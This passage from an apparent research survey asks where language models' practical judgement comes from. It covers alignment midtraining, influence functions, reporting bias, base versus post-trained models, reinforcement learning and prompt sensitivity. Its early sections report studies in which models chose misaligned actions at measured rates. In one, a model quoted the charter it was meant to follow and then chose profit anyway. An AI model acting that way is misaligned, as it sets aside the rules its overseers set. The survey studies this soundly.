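The training data included thousands of documents for each question, so the fall from 45% to 9% might only mean that the model had learned the answers. The fall from 40% to 6% on the other questions is better evidence of a general change. The documents about badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, which did not extend to the other questions.

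All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model. The timing of the good examples made only a small difference. Adding them only in the last 1% of base training gave a misaligned-action rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout.

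Tice and colleagues also gave the models PIQA, a test of physical common sense in which the model picks which of two ways of doing a household task would work. After post-training, the ordinary model scored 66%. The one with good examples throughout scored 55%, not much better than guessing, and the one that had them only at the end scored 63%. The order of the training text also changed between runs, and they lacked the resources to repeat the training to measure chance variation. Still, the results are a reason not to treat good judgement as a single quantity that better data always raises.

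The effect proved fragile in later tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained versions of a model the size of o4-mini on the midtraining part of the same synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens of each kind. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the documents about good and bad behavior had similar effects, and models trained on either kind often behaved better than those trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, neither kind made a significant difference on average. The gaps tended to shrink after the models were trained in mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

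Text from midtraining can also affect what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they were trained on beforehand. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust such effects are. They invented a shipping business in which a dispatcher either maximizes profit or obeys a charter. They trained a large model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favored profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

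Both versions of the model could still explain the charter, and they endorsed it about equally often. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues found that a model often reasoned about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose profit anyway. Several of the 2026 papers on hidden constraints describe similar behavior, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't act on it.

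Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without giving examples of anyone following them. For practical judgement, this suggests that stories of people taking their cars to be washed may teach a model more than a statement that the car has to be at the car wash. But the charter was new to the model, whereas everyday rules appear throughout ordinary text.

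### Influence functions

Companies train their largest models once, on trillions of tokens, and no one can retrain such a model over and over, leaving out a different document each time. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives this as the reason for using influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how a small change in a document's weight in training would affect the finished model.

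The calculation has three parts. One is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to make that answer more likely. Another is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the document, which gives the direction in which extra emphasis on the document would push the weights. The third is the curvature of the overall training error, which determines how far the weights would move before the rest of the data pulled them back. In symbols,

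influence = −(gradient of the answer)ᵀ × (curvature)⁻¹ × (gradient of the document's error)

Suppose a model had a single weight. As that weight increases, the log-probability of "drive" rises by 3 per unit and the error on a page about car washes falls by 0.4 per unit. If the curvature of the training error is 2, the page's influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6, so emphasizing the page in training makes "drive" more likely. In a real model, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for each of billions of weights. No computer can handle the full table, so researchers approximate it, for example by treating the layers as independent.

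Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems. The models had 7 and 35 billion weights. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematics problems almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

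A document that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type with different numbers. This was clearest for finding the slope of a line, where the top 100 or so documents often included code or text explaining the procedure. The models also depended less on any single document for mathematics than for facts. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many worked cases instead of looking up answers. To check that the scores had some causal meaning, they removed high-scoring documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

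If practical judgement works similarly, a model might answer the car wash question using pages about taking a dog to the groomer or a watch to be mended. The study didn't test this, and its models could already solve at least 80% of problems of the types it used. Later work supports the contrast between facts and reasoning but has made researchers more careful about the method. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, cites tracing studies that found memorization-like support for knowledge and more general support for reasoning. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that science and mathematics text gains influence late in pretraining, so results also depend on which stage of pretraining is studied.

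*Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a high score can also mislead, because it may come from a feature that merely accompanies the one a researcher is looking for. For instance, a page might score highly for the car wash question because it also ends by offering two options. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

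### Text matching

Text matching searches the corpus for passages that resemble the answer, without using the model's weights. A common formula, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Rare words count for more, repeated words add progressively less, and long documents get no advantage for their length. BM25 sometimes does better and sometimes worse than gradient-based methods in tests of whether a method can find the known source of a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that these tests differ in corpus, questions and task, so they can't show why.

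OLMoTrace searches an index of a model's training data for phrases from a response and returns the documents that contain them word for word. It works with the OLMo models, whose training data is public. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it on 26,382 English responses that a 32-billion-weight OLMo model gave to moral questions. They merged overlapping matches, then ranked the source documents with BM25. Over 90% of the documents came from one large web crawl, and 96.4% came from pretraining rather than later stages.

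Only about 3.1% of the words and word pieces in the responses were part of a match, and most matches were in the reasoning, not the verdict. Right and wrong answers had almost the same overlap, so the right answers don't seem to come from more copying. Farid and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that the model abstracts from many sources. That is plausible, but a model that had memorized a verdict and reworded it would also show little overlap.

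They also point out that a match doesn't establish that a document caused a judgement. Suppose a model answers "drive, because the car has to be there", and a search finds a forum post with the same words. A model trained without the post may have answered identically, because thousands of other pages teach the same lesson or because the phrase is so common that any fluent writer would produce it. A document can also influence an answer without matching it. Matlin and colleagues cite research in which the most influential examples for a fact never stated it, and instead taught the model what kind of answer was likely. A search for matching words would miss those examples.

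Removing training documents to test their effect on a model can give misleading results if that effect is spread over too many documents. In a 2025 experiment by Coalson and others, which Matlin and colleagues discuss, dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on a small model's toxic language reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing particular clusters of words during training worked much better. Whole documents were too large a unit to remove because much of their content was harmless.

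### Word frequencies

Counting words is cruder still, but it can cover an entire corpus. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured how well a corpus matches a test's vocabulary by counting how often each word appears in both. A word that makes up one in eight of the corpus's words gets a score of 3 bits, since 8 is 2 to the power of 3, and one that makes up one in 64 gets 6. The average of these scores, weighted by how often each word appears in the test, is the unigram cross-entropy. A lower figure means a closer match.

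For example, suppose half the words in a test are "car" and half are "wash". A corpus where each makes up one word in eight gives a figure of 3 bits. A corpus where "car" is one word in four and "wash" is one in 64 gives (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 bits, so it is a worse match, even though the two words together are slightly more common in it.

Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.36 billion weights from scratch on different corpora. The largest models scored higher on all eight of the tests they highlight when trained on the corpus that more closely matched the test. Because corpora differ in many other ways, Kim and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment. They selected the 20% of documents in a single corpus that best matched the combined vocabulary of seven commonsense and science tests, then trained on the same number of tokens as before.

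With one corpus, the average score of a model with 1.34 billion weights rose from 59.1% to 61.9% on the seven tests. On four other tests, including CommonsenseQA and another test of social common sense, its average rose only from 42.6% to 43.4%, less than the variation between training runs. With a second corpus, the gain on the seven tests was about 4.1 points in one comparison. After Kim and colleagues removed documents that shared long phrases with the tests, 3.4 points remained, so copied questions account for little of the gain.

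A model's score on a commonsense test thus depends partly on whether its training text used the same words as the test, and gains on some tests may not carry over to others. But the measure ignores word order, so it would give the same value for "drive the car to the wash" and "wash the car to the drive". It also failed to predict which training corpus would lead to better scores on tests of grammar or arithmetic. The main experiments covered only base models, whose limits on commonsense tests depend partly on the prompt.

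### What people leave unsaid

All these methods look for useful text, but much common sense concerns things that people rarely write down. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this problem in 2013 as reporting bias. People write about what is unusual or important, so how often a corpus mentions something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Murders appear in text far out of proportion to how often they happen, while breathing and blinking hardly appear at all. Similarly, someone who writes about a trip to the car wash seldom mentions taking the car.

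People rarely mention ordinary events in writing, so a program that only counted statements would learn a distorted picture of the world. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested in 2020 whether neural language models overcome this problem. The models of that time were better than simple counting at judging how plausible ordinary events are, but they tended to overestimate very rare events, which worsened the bias toward them.

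A model could learn an obvious, unstated fact in several ways. Text often depends on such facts without mentioning them. In a story where a driver goes to the car wash, closes the windows and watches the brushes move over the windshield, each sentence is easier to predict if the model keeps track of where the car is. Instructions, complaints and beginners' questions also state what other writing leaves out. Ruis and colleagues' findings suggest that a model can carry a procedure over from one case to another, at least in mathematics. The SynPro results are consistent with this, since rewriting the same documents brought out more everyday knowledge than the original wording had.

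None of this guarantees that a model will use an unstated fact when a short distance cues its usual answer, "walk." Reporting bias could affect the car wash question in two ways, since training text may rarely mention that the car has to be there but often advise walking short distances.

### Common sense as agreement among people

The studies described so far treat common sense as having correct answers. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, argue that people disagree too much about common sense to treat it this way, and define it instead as knowledge that members of a group share and know they share.

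Nguyen and colleagues used 4,407 short statements from news, political emails, books of sayings, AI datasets and online participants. They recruited 2,046 English-speaking US residents, with an average age of 44, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. Each statement received about 23 ratings. The researchers then asked 35 language models the same two questions, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 and LLaMA.

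A model's consensus score is how often it agrees with the human majority, and its awareness score is how often it correctly predicts that majority. The overall score is the square root of their product, so a model with 80% consensus and 90% awareness would score about 85%. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and outperformed 64.5% of the participants. But 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median, and Claude 3 Opus outperformed only about a third of participants. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model about a sixteenth the size of Falcon-180B, scored 80.4%, almost the same as the best GPT-4 version at 80.6%.

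Nguyen and colleagues cannot firmly explain why some smaller open models succeed, but they suggest that differences in training data may explain why models of similar size vary so much. Small size is not an advantage in itself, since within a family of models a tenfold increase in size went with an average gain of 8.6 points, and the smallest Flan-T5 scored only 34.2%.

The scoring may also play a part. Just over half of the people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus lost consensus points for disagreeing, although it correctly predicted that most people would agree. A model that questions popular sayings will score lower than one that accepts them, though few people would call questioning them a lack of practical judgement.

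In another comparison, Nguyen and colleagues treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They then checked whether this population agreed and split on the same statements as people did. The best models reached a correlation of 0.43 with the human results, while two random halves of the human sample reached 0.60 with each other. GPT-4o reached 0.13, less than the older GPT-3.5 at 0.33. Nguyen and colleagues think that heavy post-training may be responsible, because it pushes models toward a single confident answer. Such a model might give the answer most people would give, even if its probability of "yes" is a poor estimate of how many would disagree.

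Nearly all the models did better on statements of fact and statements about the physical world than on figures of speech or social matters. This seems to count against a strong form of reporting bias, under which plain physical facts should be the hardest to learn from text. However, people also agree with one another more about these statements. The car wash question also requires thinking of a fact unprompted, which is harder than agreeing with one already stated.

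By this measure, a model has common sense only relative to a group, and the group here was Americans doing paid tasks online. Another group might have different assumptions. In a town where car washers come to the customer's house, walking 50 meters to fetch one would be sensible. A model trained mostly on text from places with drive-through car washes would have no basis for that answer unless the prompt mentioned the local practice.

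Farid and colleagues put moral questions to 13 open models, and the results give some idea of whose judgements the training data reflect. For one set of dilemmas, native speakers of six languages had supplied their own answers. The models agreed with those answers most in English, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a set of Chinese questions with Chinese answers, the models did slightly better in English than in Chinese, and best in Russian. The lower scores in Hindi may partly reflect weaker command of the language, and not only unfamiliar values.

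When a Qwen model explained its answers, it reasoned mainly from consequences in five of the six languages, all but Hindi. Yet the text that OLMoTrace matched to responses in each language was mostly in that language, including 89% of the web sources for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. Farid and colleagues conclude that a model can draw on local text without adopting local moral reasoning. The evidence is indirect, because the explanations came from Qwen and the matched text from OLMo, and the two models were trained on different data.

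## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

A model's judgement can also depend on post-training, not just on pretraining and the prompt. Suppose a base model answers "walk" to the car wash question and the assistant trained from it answers "drive". Post-training may have taught the assistant something new about errands, or it may only have taught it to use what the base model had already learned.

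### How to test a base model

Comparing base and post-trained models is awkward because a base model only continues text. Given a bare question, it may repeat the question, add others like it or supply background (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*). Testers therefore write a prompt whose natural continuation is an answer, for instance by adding the labels "Question" and "Answer" or a few worked examples. Or they compare the probabilities that the model gives to a set of options, without asking it for an answer.

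In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) used the second method on Gopher, a base model with 280 billion weights. They averaged the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, so that long options weren't penalized for their length, and counted the highest-scoring option as Gopher's answer. As a control, they scored the same options without the question.

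| Test | Guessing | Gopher, options only | Gopher, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a story continues) | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |
| Social IQa (how people feel and react) | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| PIQA (how to do a household task) | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |

Including the question raised the PIQA score by only 7 points. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the options contain cues that let a model choose correctly without reasoning about the question. Some of those cues may reflect real knowledge, since workable instructions can look more sensible than unworkable ones even to a reader who doesn't know the task. But a model that answers PIQA correctly this way hasn't matched an answer to a situation, as the car wash question requires. Larger models were also better at answering without the question. From the smallest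 model to Gopher, the HellaSwag score rose by 31 points without the question and by 51 with it.

The scoring method mattered too. A model with 7 billion weights scored between 50.8% and 70.5% on HellaSwag, depending on the combination of scoring rule and prompt format. Suppose, for example, that the car wash question raises the probability of "walk" from 3% to 6% and that of "drive" from 1% to 4%. With the same weights and prompt, a rule that picks the likelier word gives "walk", while a rule that picks the word whose probability grew by the larger factor gives "drive".

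These results are now mainly of historical interest. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 100 trillion weights to match people on three of the four tests. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4, with worked examples in the prompt, scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, which is about as well as people do, and 87.5% on WinoGrande. OpenAI didn't publish options-only scores, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better use of the question. Still, a model can evidently do well on such tests before any post-training.

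### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use when responding to people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

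Zhou and colleagues trained a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote most of the others themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. In 43% of cases, they judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's. They also tended to prefer it to a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found that 88% met the prompt's requirements.

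Lin and colleagues asked whether post-training was needed at all. They had a Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 queries and checked which tokens its base model rated most likely at each point in the answers. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the exceptions were words such as "However" and "Thank", which set the tone of an answer or introduce a caution.

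They then wrote a prompt, URIAL, with general instructions and three worked examples in an assistant's style. The examples were the same for every query, so they contained nothing specific to the problem. With this prompt, the Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B base models matched or beat their post-trained versions on ratings of helpfulness, factuality and other qualities. Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location would predict this kind of result.

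The token comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The base model was always given the chat model's answer up to that point, so its predictions could match nearly every later word because the chat model's earlier words made them predictable. An average over all tokens can also hide a difference in the one token that determines the answer. Two models' predictions might match on 95% of an answer about the car wash and differ on "walk" or "drive".

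### Criticisms of the hypothesis

URIAL did less well in later tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* In this benchmark, GPT-4 gives marks out of 10 for a model's replies to an opening request and a follow-up. The GPT-4 base model with URIAL averaged 6.50, against 8.99 for the post-trained GPT-4. Most of the gap was in the follow-ups, where the scores were 5.04 and 9.03. This was partly because the examples in the URIAL prompt had only one turn. Adding a second turn to them raised the follow-up score of another base model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.31 to 6.44.

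Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from the settings for choosing each next token. With those settings, one Mistral base model scored 6.61 on opening requests without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The post-trained version did about equally well under all the settings they tried. One benefit of post-training may therefore be that it makes a model more reliable under ordinary conditions, and perhaps less dependent on the exact wording of a prompt.

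Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected to measuring a model's success by how often its responses are preferred. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' responses, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time. A judge that rewards style over correctness in arithmetic could do the same with practical advice. For example, it might prefer a friendly, well-organized answer that recommends walking to the car wash, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

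Formatting errors mostly disappeared after the first 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as more were added. Raghavendra and colleagues infer that a model doesn't learn all its capabilities in pretraining, though they allow that it may instead be learning to apply capabilities it already has. The second explanation is consistent with much of the hypothesis, and an accuracy curve can't show which explanation is right.

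### Measuring what is left to add

Part of the trouble is that "knowledge", "capability" and "superficial" had no agreed definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length:

complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using the model's weights

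The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the weights. The hypothesis is then that pretrained weights make short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

The three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That supports the hypothesis for good performance, but the best performance required a much longer program. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining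 makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. They note that the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the effect.

Their definition makes the dispute more precise, because a critic who finds that 1,000 examples aren't enough and a supporter who gets 72% from half a kilobyte may both be right about different target scores. But it leaves out the effort of finding the program. A 545-byte prompt may exist that no one can think of, and the hardness result of Yu and colleagues suggests that a search can take impractically long. An ability that only an undiscovered prompt can reach is of little use to someone typing a question about an errand.

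### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

The early assistants learned mostly from examples and human preferences. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the model learns only from its own attempts, this raises the question of whether it can learn to do anything it couldn't do already.

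Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the invented example below, training makes a model much better at one problem but unable to solve the other.

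| Invented example | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 100 attempts | Trained, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Average | 3.5% | 30% | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the base model when each gets one attempt, but far worse when each gets 100. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover, usually less extreme, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger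 model's written solutions, did expand the range of problems the smaller model could solve.

The base models received no worked examples, even though such models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical replies without them. Some of the gain on a single attempt may therefore come from learning to reply in the expected format.

Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes on the hardest problems and found it sound in most cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, the trained model does better on some mathematics tests, though not on Minerva. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of attempts succeed.

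The choice of measure matters even more for a question with two options, because a model guessing at random has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. By pass@10, 20 of Wunderlich's 53 models could solve the car wash question, but five chose "drive" every time. The second count matters more to anyone relying on a single answer.

### When to reason and how

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a trained model's skill in its base model. They sorted the sentences of trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that makes it write sentences of that type. The base model then solved mathematics problems while the trained model determined which adjustment to apply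 and when.

For models trained by reinforcement learning alone, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained model while adjusting only about 5–12% of the tokens. For distilled models it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning habits it already has, while distillation also teaches new habits. Choosing the adjustments at random cut the recovery to 20–28%, so their timing and type mattered. But on the two harder test sets, the hybrids built from the 7B and 32B models recovered only about 50–60% of the gap, so the larger models may have learned something else.

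A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a small base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain, and a user could supply that word. The other useful substitutions required consulting the trained model at every step, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect.

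Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they were trained from, and separated answering correctly from finishing within the length limit. If a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, it scores 42%. Finishing 90% would raise the score to 63%, even if the share of finished answers that were right stayed the same. Under tight limits, most of the changes Yang measured came from finishing more answers. Where the starting model already had room to finish, the trained model was right more often, but problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points on any test set.

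### Evidence for new abilities

Other 2026 studies found that reinforcement learning did enable models to solve problems they had rarely or never solved before. In the controlled setting of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a base model almost never solved the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved them reliably in 16. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model also lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, because the model may settle on a wrong approach during training before it finds the right one.

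*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. It argues that training makes a model better at steps it can already do, which lets it combine many of them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete all ten about six times in a million, so even 1,024 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will succeed on 35% of attempts. Whether this is a new ability is partly a matter of definition, because the model could already do each step but would almost never have solved the whole problem.

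The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning let models solve more instances of a logic puzzle that is probably rare in pretraining text. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), models learned to use a search tool. On one group of search questions, five became solvable and one stopped being solvable after reinforcement learning, compared with three and seven after training on examples. On mathematics, which the training had left out, three problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable after reinforcement learning. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes add abilities.

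### Carrying the results over to everyday judgement

None of these reinforcement learning experiments tested everyday advice. Venhoff and colleagues say that their types of reasoning are biased toward mathematics, which makes them hard to use for testing other subjects. The best evidence that training carries over to other subjects comes from physics, where a solver must first decide which effects matter. Sixteen of Yang's 20 models had enough room to finish, and all sixteen became more reliable on physics problems, although their training was almost entirely in mathematics. The average gain was only about 3 points. Physics problems also obviously need analysis, whereas the car wash question looks as if it needs none.

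If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to check its work, it could help with hidden constraints by making the model check the purpose of the trip. But it might not help, because mathematics problems normally include everything needed to solve them, so a model rewarded on them gets little practice in looking for missing information. A program can seldom check everyday advice, so developers who want to train judgement directly have to rely more on examples and graders, with the risk of rewarding style that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

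A direct test would give a base model and the assistant trained from it the same questions with hidden constraints, and compare the probability each assigns to the right action. Each model would need to be tested with both a continuation-style prompt and a chat-style one. Otherwise the prompt could differ along with the training, and the base model might fail only because it lacked a prompt it could continue.

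## Experiments that reword a prompt without changing its meaning

The strictest way to test the effect of a prompt's wording is to keep the model's weights and the prompt's meaning fixed. A tester asks one model the same question in several forms that differ only in wording or layout, such as "Should I walk or drive?" and "Is it better to go on foot or by car?", and compares the answers. A careful person would give the same answer to every form, so if the model's answers differ systematically, something about the wording other than its meaning must be affecting them.

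### Measuring prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change when someone rewords a prompt but keeps its meaning. The usual measure is spread, as defined by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy, over a set of equivalent prompts

A model that scores 80% with one layout and 65% with another has a spread of at least 15 points. But spread is a difference between average scores, which can stay the same while individual answers change. In this invented example, a model chooses between walking and driving for four errands.

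| Invented example | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the car washed | Right | Wrong |
| Having a tire changed | Right | Right |
| Buying a gift card at the car wash | Wrong | Right |
| Returning a rental car | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |

The spread is zero, yet the model changed its answer on two of the four errands. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with output consistency, the share of questions that get the same answer under every prompt, which is 50% here. Someone choosing a model from a ranking may care mostly about spread, but consistency matters more to someone who asks one question once.

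A master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, connects the two measures. For each question, Sadrieh takes the gap between the best and worst result across wordings, and averages these gaps to get the local span. The global span is the gap between the best and worst wording's average score, and it can never exceed the local span. Then

interaction fraction = 1 − (global span / local span)

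In the table, the local span is 50 points and the global span is 0, so the interaction fraction is 100%. The two wordings do equally well overall, but each is better for one errand. If wording B had kept both of A's right answers and added two more, both spans would be 50 points and the fraction would be 0.

Sadrieh trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights and tested them on 11 datasets, where the fraction averaged 54%. It averaged about 40% on the five datasets that test common sense (COPA, HellaSwag, StoryCloze, WinoGrande and the Winograd Schema Challenge). It was only 15% on HellaSwag, because a few of that dataset's templates did badly on nearly every question. On the other datasets, a good part of the sensitivity would remain even if a developer found the best single template, because the best wording differs from question to question.

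Random variation in a model's answers can look like sensitivity to wording. Some models in Wunderlich's car wash test gave mixed answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who had instead tried ten wordings once each might have blamed the wording. Researchers avoid this by making the model always choose its most likely next token, or by repeating each wording many times. The number of wordings also affects the result, because adding one can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but can't narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen the gap by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

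### Early results

Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of a prompt, such as its capitalization, spacing, punctuation and option numbering. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion weights was 76 points.

One task was to sort short passages by the type of stereotype they involved: gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing at random among the four types would give about 25%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the 4.3%. A model that gave nearly every passage the same uncommon label could score that badly.

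Good layouts were also hard to find through a series of small edits. Two edits in a row moved accuracy in the same direction 32–34% of the time, close to the 33% expected if the three accuracy scores were in random order. A layout that worked well for one model also did not reliably suit another. When one LLaMA-2 model beat another by at least 2 points with one layout, the other model led by at least 2 points with a different layout in about 14% of cases.

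Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of instructions. They had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 paraphrases, checked them by hand, and collected results on 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by an average of 28% but raised a larger Flan-T5 model's performance by 46%.

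Rewording the prompts also changed how the models ranked. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order with every wording and close to 0 if the orders have little in common. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54. It was 0.52 on WinoWhy, a commonsense test based on Winograd sentences, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On one of these, a model ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. A claim that one model has more common sense than another may therefore hold only for the wording used in the test.

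### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

These results also depend on how a program grades the answers. Suppose it accepts only the word "drive" as the answer to the car wash question. If a model replies "drive" to one wording and "You should take the car" to another, its score drops from 100% to 0%, although its advice is the same.

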